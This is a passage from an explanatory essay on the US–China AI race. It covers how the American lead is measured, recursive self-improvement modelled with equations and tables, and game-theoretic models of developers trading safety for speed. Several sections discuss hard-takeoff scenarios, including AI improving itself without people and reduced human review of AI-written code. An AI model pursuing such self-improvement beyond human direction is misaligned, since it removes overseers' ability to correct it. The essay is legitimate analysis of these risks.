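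American officials may not be much reassured in any case, because a follower that copies each advance within months will eventually reach AGI if its rival does, whatever its stated plans. Still, a follower puts less pressure on the leader than a rival trying to reach AGI first, and if Washington has mistaken a follower for such a rival, it is hurrying more than it needs to.

### How large the American lead is

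The American lead over China looks tiny when measured in percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. Stanford's earlier figure was lower, so the difference is probably due to rounding or different measures.

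The American lead looks more substantial when measured in time. Volz and Metz report that Western experts generally put it at around six months. 80,000 Hours cites a comparison across dozens of tests in which the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

A percentage and a number of months can both describe the same gap. Suppose the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model 87.5, a difference of less than 3%. If American scores rose by 5 points over the past year, the Chinese model is six months behind. If they rose by 30 points, it is one month behind. Percentages also depend on where a scale starts. Many leaderboards rate models the way chess federations rate players, so the leader might have 1,500 points and the runner-up 1,460, a gap of 2.7%. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would raise that figure to 8% without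 any change in the models.

Public tests also exclude models that companies have not released. A Chinese industry speaker quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* suspects that American firms have more advanced systems in-house, which would make the real gap larger than the published one. The published gap also fluctuates. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American developers had released new models.

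RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues for watching computing power instead of such rankings. AI systems will increasingly do the work of remote employees, and the number an economy can employ depends on its computing power. The United States had about ten times as much as China at the time. If both countries had equally good models and China could run one million AI workers, the United States could run ten million. 80,000 Hours more recently estimated the ratio at 16 to 1.

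Researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind the United States based on computing power alone, twice the measured lag. Distillation, or training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, may explain most of the difference. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap. Part of China's speed therefore comes from American progress, and the size of the American lead depends on how well American companies guard their models.

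The Stanford figures reported by Business Today show how much the answer changes with the thing measured:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Major AI models built in 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | under $14.3 billion disclosed |
| Share of AI patents granted in 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Share of AI research papers in 2024 | 7.6% | 17.8% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited in 2024 | 46 | 41 |

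China also installs more industrial robots than any other country, which matters if the contest is about using AI widely. The investment figure leaves out much of the Chinese state's spending. Patents are weak evidence of who has the best model, since China could hold three-quarters of them and still be six months behind. The United States is far ahead in revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

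### Is any lead large enough?

Amodei would slow down by no more than the American lead, and he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. No one had a clear answer, but Qian writes that the policies they supported suggested "the larger, the better".

She thinks the demand for a lead has no natural limit because it follows the perceived threat from China, which benchmarks do little to change. When Chinese models trail in tests, people point to some other Chinese advantage. She examines six of these, and finds that most have little to do with frontier capability:

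- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- **Talent:** Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Data:** Surveillance supplies plenty of raw data, but developers increasingly rely on later stages of training that need specialised material, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of it abroad.

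The other three are commercial success, the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy. As long as a new worry replaces each old one, the condition "get ahead first" is never met and becomes a permanent argument against regulating speed.

Recent statements from Washington fit this account. Sacks argued for speed because the lead was small, while Trump saw no need to cooperate because it was large, so they supported much the same policy from opposite estimates. But Trump is an imperfect example. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he has also called the danger a "hoax". If he believes that, he has no reason to slow down, whatever the size of the lead.

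A defender of larger leads can reply that a government can want a larger lead and still use the one it has. Under Amodei's rule, each month of lead permits up to a month of slowdown, so nobody has to decide first how large a lead is enough. Uncertainty about the lead justifies a limited safety margin. Suppose safety work requires a four-month delay and the lead is six months, give or take three. In the worst case the lead is only three months and the delay would lose it, so a cautious government would want a measured lead of at least seven months. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, a government that underestimated China might never get the chance to correct its mistake.

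This reply shows that wanting a bigger lead can be rational. It doesn't justify the position of officials who never name a figure, because no one can tell whether any lead would satisfy them. It also shows a limit in Qian's argument. She judges China's advantages by whether they would matter during a slowdown, but abundant electricity could matter a good deal later, once China makes enough advanced chips of its own.

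### How companies and governments push each other

Companies can use fear of China to argue for policies that benefit them. In July 2026, when officials in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models, Huang published an open letter arguing that such models were vital to American leadership. More than 100 companies signed it, the Internet Governance Project reports. Huang has also warned that China is "nanoseconds behind", and he proposes selling it more chips, which would benefit Nvidia. Anthropic and OpenAI have warned officials about Chinese distillation, and measures against it would protect their products from cheaper copies. A company's financial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but much of what officials hear about the Chinese threat comes from companies with a financial interest in how the government responds.

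Governments in turn treat the companies' success as the nation's. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump linked American leadership in AI to national security, economic security and "dominance across many domains". A company can then argue that a rule delaying its next model would help China. Chinese officials see that model as Chen described, as a more capable tool for attacking their networks, which gives them a reason to support their own developers. American companies cite those developers' releases when the next rule is proposed.

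Neither government orders private companies to train models faster. Washington affects the pace mostly by choosing not to impose limits, so competing companies, customers and investors set the speed. Rivalry between the two governments is therefore probably a weaker direct cause of haste than commercial competition, but it makes a common rule much harder to agree on.

According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the dominant view in Washington is that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and this view helps drive hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Späth also thinks that, for these two countries, whoever gets there first will win. But he finds that open models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months. If that continues, the winner's lead will be short, and it could be decisive only if AI advanced extraordinarily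 fast during those months.

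## How a race could lead to a hard takeoff, and what could prevent one

AI could advance that fast through recursive self-improvement, and developers already have their own models do part of their research. Whether progress then accelerates or peters out depends on which grows faster, the effort AI puts into research or the difficulty of the next improvement.

### The research loop as an equation

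Let S stand for the level of AI software: the algorithms, training methods, data and surrounding tools that determine how much useful work a given set of chips can do. When S doubles, the same chips do twice as much. If AI does all the research, a simple model of its progress is:

growth rate of S = a × S^k

The constant a sets the starting speed. The exponent k is positive if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down, and negative if the slowdown is larger. When k is zero, the two effects cancel and S doubles at regular intervals.

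Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes 2^−k times as long as the one before it. With k = 0.5, that factor is about 0.71, so the first four doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. The total time for any number of doublings stays under about 20.5 months, which is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707). With k = −0.5, the factor is about 1.41, and the first four doublings take 6, 8.5, 12 and 17 months.

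The table follows a leader and a rival on the same path, with the rival six months behind.

| k | Fifth doubling takes | S reaches 32 times its starting level after | S reaches 1,024 times its starting level after | Leader's S compared with the rival's at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 months | 16.9 months | 19.8 months | 108 times as high |
| 0 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 2 times as high |
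| −0.5 | 2 years | 5.6 years | 37 years | 1.03 times as high |

When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as good as the rival's in every row. With k = 0.5, the leader then goes from 32 times its starting level to 1,024 times in three months, and the same six-month lead becomes a gap that the rival can't close. That would be a hard takeoff if it took AI from human level to superintelligence, but nobody knows how much software would have to improve for that to happen.

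With k = 0.5, the equation makes S infinite after 20.5 months. But there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and k has to fall as software approaches it. The equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, the months a training run takes, and any work that only people can do. All of these would make progress slower than the table suggests. The equation also omits growth in the number of chips, which would make progress faster.

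A negative k doesn't guarantee a gentle takeoff either. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes a case in which the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 35% longer. Even with this slowdown, software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the recent yearly pace of AI progress from all sources, including better and more numerous chips. Their example assumes AI systems that can already do all of a developer's research.

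### What a race can change

Competition mostly affects the starting speed and the starting date. A company that fears falling behind can move chips from serving customers to research, or let AI run experiments before its staff know how far to trust the results. Suppose this pressure doubles the speed of research at every level of S. With k = 0.5, all the doublings then fit into about 10 months instead of 20. With k = −0.5, the first doubling also takes only three months, but the next three take 4.2, 6 and 8.5 months, so progress still slows down.

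*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In its simplest model, more productive research can speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself, so rapid progress under competition does not prove that k is positive.

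Pausing to test new systems would limit how fast a takeoff could go. If a developer halted research for one month after each doubling to test what it had built, ten doublings would take about 29 months instead of 20, with k = 0.5. The time between doublings could also never fall below a month, whereas without the pauses it would shrink towards zero. S could still grow about 4,000-fold a year, so a month of testing wouldn't make such a takeoff safe. This limit also holds only if the developer keeps testing, and the faster progress becomes, the more ground it would lose to rivals by pausing for a month.

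Hurrying can make the loop start sooner, but it can't change k itself, which depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how much improvements in AI help to find them. The timing could matter because k may change. Eth and Davidson expect the returns to research to fall as software approaches its limits. They argue that the sooner AI can do all the research, the more likely it is that the returns will still be high enough for progress to accelerate.

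The commercial cycle, in which better models earn the money for more computing power, adds a second loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its most detailed model. This loop is slower because chips and data centres take much longer to build than software takes to copy. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere in the economy lead to a singularity, at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. Six years is too long to count as a hard takeoff, although growth would be very fast near the end.

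### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson explain the break-even point using AI systems that write research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and progress slows down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. At the break-even point, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, and the pace stays constant.

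The general measure is r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done doubles. If AI does all the research, k = 1 − 1/r. An r of 2 gives k = 0.5, an r of 1 gives k = 0, and an r of 2/3 gives k = −0.5. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's estimates of r for several fields, and the table adds the corresponding k.

| Field | r | k |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 |
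| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 0.29 (−0.25 to 0.58) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.71 |

Most of the central estimates are above break-even. Eth and Davidson give image recognition the most weight of the five, but even its likely range runs from well below break-even to well above it. They raise the estimates because the figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. Their best guess for current AI software is an r of 1 to 4.

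Those figures come from years in which researchers had more computing power every year. If the better algorithms came partly from the extra chips, progress would slow once the supply of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply, which puts k between −1 and 0.5. If the first doubling again took six months, the second would take a year at the low end of that range and about four months at the high end. They still consider an accelerating loop "decently likely", but the range includes both worked cases above, so it doesn't settle which is closer to the truth.

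Better statistics on the same history may not narrow the uncertainty much. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that existing estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments would be more informative. One reader raised a similar concern about a later forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. The reader objected that half the inputs to an important estimate were guesses from five laboratory employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make them look like evidence.

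### What could hold the loop back

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs and 90% to experiments and other runs whose results didn't go directly into a product. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Eth and Davidson think that capable AI could partly get around this by designing better experiments, catching bugs beforehand and stopping a run as soon as the result is clear. It could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips have so far been inconclusive.

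Some algorithms may be useful only with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 4 to 10 raises capability from 40 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows too. There is good evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, which would favour a slower takeoff. But researchers may have found mostly algorithms that help large runs most because they expected to have more computing power each year. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of algorithms and find them.

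Training time is another limit, since the largest runs can take months. If each new generation of AI needs a long run before it can help with research, the doublings can't keep getting shorter. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, it could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still make the system ten times larger. They conclude that training time would probably delay an accelerating loop rather than prevent it.

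Work that AI can't speed up limits progress more as everything else gets faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for writing code and two for people to review it. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks. If AI writes it instantly, the project still takes two weeks, so the speedup can't exceed a factor of five. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A developer under pressure could review less, which would speed up the loop but give people fewer chances to notice a mistake that might be dangerous.

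Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that it is good at and then stalls on the rest. For example, software that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. AI's abilities may also improve unevenly, because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster and much harder to check whether a business strategy is wise. The loop could therefore produce AI that is superb at mathematics and programming but not at most other intellectual work, which would fall short of superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they warn that it could spread, for example if an AI working on narrow benchmarks discovered a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

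Local opposition to data centres could also slow a takeoff that needs more chips, but not one that runs on better software alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### How much research AI does already

In 2022, the best AI systems could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. That rose to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by early 2026, according to *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI. Clark argues that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours, which would put it within reach of these systems, though deciding which tasks are worth doing is a different skill.

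In a comparison by Anthropic, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Other results are mixed. The latest models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of code more efficient, but they often fail at complex debugging.

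Companies also report large changes in how they work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures research progress directly. Engineers can merge much more code without having many new ideas, and a share that grew 100-fold could still be small if it started out tiny.

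Self-reported productivity is closer to the quantity in the equation. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, put the figure at 1.4 to 2 times. But people often misjudge their own productivity. In an earlier METR experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower, even though the programmers thought they had worked faster.

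Cunningham and colleagues use these reports to ask whether the loop already sustains itself. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep the loop going without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would meet the threshold if it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

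They estimate that the actual gain in productivity has been about 9% per point, based on a fourfold gain while Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. On these numbers, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

However, the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The calculation uses a threefold gain in efficiency per year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough but a gain of 4% still would not. Recent models have also helped research more per point than earlier ones did, which the average doesn't show. Two of the researchers call the calibration "very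 loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Forecasts differ widely too. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are partly compatible, because an AI that can build its successor won't necessarily make each new generation faster than the last. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic outlined three possible futures in June 2026: the trend stalls, AI makes research far more efficient while people still set its direction, or AI improves itself without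 people. Anthropic considered the first unlikely and saw itself on the second path.

### Whether close rivals make progress smoother

Competition may also make a sudden jump less likely. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the world, so the full version would change it less than people imagine.

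Competition between developers could make a hard takeoff less likely. A developer with no rivals may leave valuable improvements unused for years, and the first AI able to do research could then adopt them all at once. If ten well-funded developers are looking for the same improvements, one of them will probably find each improvement soon after it becomes feasible. The AI that takes over the research will then have fewer easy gains left, and competing companies will be only slightly behind.

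According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of this debate from the economist Robin Hanson. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a much more abrupt change. Part of the disagreement is about what "slow" means. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. That would still be far faster than any growth on record, and the definition doesn't limit how fast growth could be afterward.

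Smooth progress can be fast. The path with k = 0.5 has no jumps, yet its later doublings take weeks. An earlier model by Davidson, which the American funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates the length of a takeoff by dividing the distance AI has to cover by its average speed. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, AI in this model takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. If k is positive, small steps and close rivals don't prevent a hard takeoff, but they make a warning beforehand more likely.

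Developers' public models perform similarly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds a gap of only 22 rating points between the first and fourth American companies on a leaderboard of users' votes in March 2026. Under the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth company's about 53% of the time. But a developer could keep a stronger model unreleased and use it for its own research. Its rivals then couldn't compare their models with it or train them on its answers, a practice called distillation.

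Even a short lead could become important once software is improving very quickly. If k = 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months, a developer with today's typical lead of seven weeks has software 23% better than its rival's when it completes its first doubling, and about 12 times as good when it completes its tenth. The gap would be much smaller if the two companies shared their discoveries, but a developer that believes its software is improving this way has strong reasons to keep them secret.

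For now, developers need the revenue from their best models, which discourages them from keeping those models secret. Christiano's argument is strongest while this is true. It would weaken if a company found its best model more valuable in its own laboratory than on the market, for instance because the model was doing most of the research. Outsiders might not notice this change right away because, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out, the self-improvement loop can start to amplify itself before progress visibly speeds up.

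## A model of developers who trade safety for speed, and experiments on the choice

A developer that skips a month of testing can finish a month sooner, but its system is more likely to fail. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up for speed if a failure hurt them as much as anyone else. Even with no customers, investors or governments in the model, the teams' desire to finish first is enough to make a disaster likely, although they would rather avoid one.

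### The rules

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. If the AI succeeds, the team that built it gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead implies an e close to 1.

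Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5. If both take full precautions, their scores are −0.3 and −0.5, so A wins and its AI is certain to succeed. If B lowers its safety to 0.7, its score rises to −0.2. B then wins, with a 30% chance of disaster.

The upper limit on capability, μ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. One point seldom changes the winner when capabilities range from 0 to 10, but when they range from 0 to 0.1, the choice of precautions decides nearly every race.

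### How much safety the teams give up

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since every team faces the same problem, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

To find the equilibrium, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

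- **Gain:** Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, because the AI succeeds with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
- **Loss:** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The loss is therefore ε/n.

If the gain is larger, every team cuts its safety further. If the loss is larger, every team adds some back. The two are equal when se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

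s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5. Each wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5.

The two teams can't stay at full precautions, because each would gain by cutting first. If one team drops its safety to 0.8 while the other stays at 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 68%, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.54. The careful team's expected payoff falls to 0.32, and it can do better by cutting its own safety. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. There, dropping to 0.4 would raise a team's chance of winning to about 60% but lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24, so neither team goes further.

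The table gives the equilibrium for other values. The last two columns show each team's expected payoff in equilibrium and its expected payoff if every team took full precautions.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability limit (μ) | Risk of disaster | Each team expects | With full precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.2 |
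| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.2 |

Whenever there is any risk, every team does worse than it would have under joint caution, even though each knows exactly how likely its AI is to fail. This supports the harm claim when measured against the "slower together" baseline.

Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the danger in this example. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which also reduces the number of teams. Nobody can do much about μ, which depends on the technology, but the researchers suggest favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

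### What the teams know about each other

Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model. When two teams race with e = 1 and μ = 2 and know nothing about capabilities, they choose s = 1, so there is no risk.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, which is c/2 here. A weak team chooses less safety because it would otherwise probably lose, while a strong team can be careful and still probably win. The more capable team still wins. The higher of two capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 33%.

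If both capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level, s, only on the gap between them. With e = 1, the team behind minds a rival's success as much as a disaster, so it loses nothing by dropping every precaution. To stay ahead of a rival with no precautions, the leader must keep s no greater than the gap. The gap is less than 1 in three-quarters of such races, and the overall risk of disaster is 42%. In general, the leader chooses s = gap/e, again up to 1.

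Three pairs of teams show how much the effect of disclosure depends on the gap:

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.9 | 0.6 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 60% | 30% |
| Average over all pairs | | 33% | 42% |

A strong leader becomes much more reckless when it learns that its rival is close, while a leader that learns it is well ahead becomes more careful. On average, the added risk in close races outweighs the reduced risk in the others, which makes disclosure an "information hazard", Bostrom's term for harm from spreading true information.

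In this model, the ranking depends on the values of e and μ. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when everything is public, so disclosure between rivals lowers the risk if teams already know their own capability. Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk either. If each team knows only its own capability and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when μ = 5. When μ = 5, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

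### When disclosure calms the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. This makes a small cut in safety very valuable to teams that know they are nearly level. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck play a part as well. In their version with two teams, the chance of winning is:

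chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive it is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m = 5 and an 88% chance when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the original model.

Luck reduces the reward for cutting corners, but it also helps weaker teams win, and weaker teams take more risks. When capabilities are public, teams that are far apart quickly become more careful as luck matters more, and only closely matched teams keep racing hard. When capabilities are private, no team learns that it is safely ahead or hopelessly behind, so its behaviour changes less. Emery and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in very decisive races, those with m above about 6 when μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Below that, disclosure lowers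 the risk on average. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as either alternative, but developers who know something about their own progress can't return to it.

How decisive the real race is depends on where progress comes from. If it comes mainly from running known methods on more chips, the developer with more chips will usually win, and m is high. If it depends on finding a new algorithm, a trailing team has a better chance. Developers' heavy spending on computing power suggests a fairly decisive race, but nobody has measured m.

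The effect of disclosure also depends on what it reveals. The leading American developers' public AI models perform similarly, so more openness would probably confirm that the race is close, which is the dangerous case in both theoretical models. Disclosure could help more if one developer had an unreleased AI model far ahead of the rest, because the others might then see less reason to cut corners on safety to catch up.

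The historical evidence is mixed on whether good news about a rival calms a race. Emery and colleagues write that Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to wait for more calculations. They attribute the decision to press on partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But according to a book by Daniel Ellsberg that they cite, the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. The discovery in 1961 that there was no missile gap didn't stop the American build-up either.

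In the original model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's system can do harm, which is closer to a shared hazard. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the two teams' precautions, with weight γ on the winner's. When e = 1, neither team knows its capability, and the higher score always wins, each team chooses s = γμ/2. With μ = 1, reducing γ from 1 to 0.75 lowers each team's safety from 0.5 to 0.375 and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 62.5%. Each team now gets only part of the benefit of its own care and relies partly on its rival's. Known capabilities add a further danger, because the losing team is usually the weaker one and so tends to take fewer precautions.

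### A race of many rounds

A single choice of safety can't show how a team reacts when it sees its rival cutting corners. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled the race as a repeated game in which two players choose SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. An UNSAFE player moves 1.5 times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions, which is 1 unit per round. In each round the players also divide 4 units of income from their existing products, in proportion to their speed:

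| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays SAFE** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays UNSAFE** | 2.4 | 2 |

A player earns more in every round by choosing UNSAFE, whatever the rival does. Whoever completes all the steps first wins a large prize, and players who finish together share it. At the end, a player who has always chosen UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and one who has chosen it half the time loses everything with probability p/2.

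Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 virtual players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move. When the prize is close and much larger than the income from each round, two thresholds determine the outcome.

Two SAFE players share the prize. Two UNSAFE players also share it and reach it 1.5 times as fast, but they lose it with probability p. The two pairs earn at the same average rate when 1.5 × (1 − p) = 1, or p ≈ 0.33, and the SAFE pair earns more when p is higher.

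The players don't become cautious at that point, however. If a player is equally likely to meet a SAFE or an UNSAFE rival, playing SAFE earns half the prize against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one, or a quarter on average. Playing UNSAFE earns the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half against an UNSAFE one, or three-quarters on average, and does so 1.5 times as fast. SAFE does better only if 0.25 is more than 0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − p), which requires p to be above 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, a range Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, the virtual players mostly end up playing UNSAFE, although all of them would earn more if everyone played SAFE.

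Below 0.33, being UNSAFE is better for the players themselves, so Han and colleagues warn that safety rules could reduce welfare in that range. Their measure of welfare covers only what the players earn, so a risk worth taking for two companies may still be bad for everyone else. They also tested setbacks that hit the other racers and found similar results.

The outcome depends heavily on the length of the race. With p = 0.6, UNSAFE players take over when the prize is near, but SAFE players and copiers take over when it is far away. In a very long race, the prize adds little to each round, so players care more about ordinary income. They can even become too cautious. Suppose that UNSAFE players have a 50% chance of exposure in each round, which costs them that round's income. Two UNSAFE players then earn an average of 1.5 units per round, while two SAFE players earn 1. Yet the population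 can settle on SAFE even when p is low, because a SAFE player takes the whole market whenever its rival is exposed. If developers believe that AGI is only a year or two away, the short race is the better comparison, and that belief makes caution harder to maintain.

The virtual players in these simulations all compete on equal terms. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) gave them unequal connections, so that a few players compete in many races and most in only a few. UNSAFE play became much less common for almost all the values they tested. It hardly changed in a regular grid where each player has four neighbours. The researchers conclude that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential players, whose behaviour would then spread. This may be less helpful at the frontier, where only a handful of developers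 all compete directly.

### People playing the race

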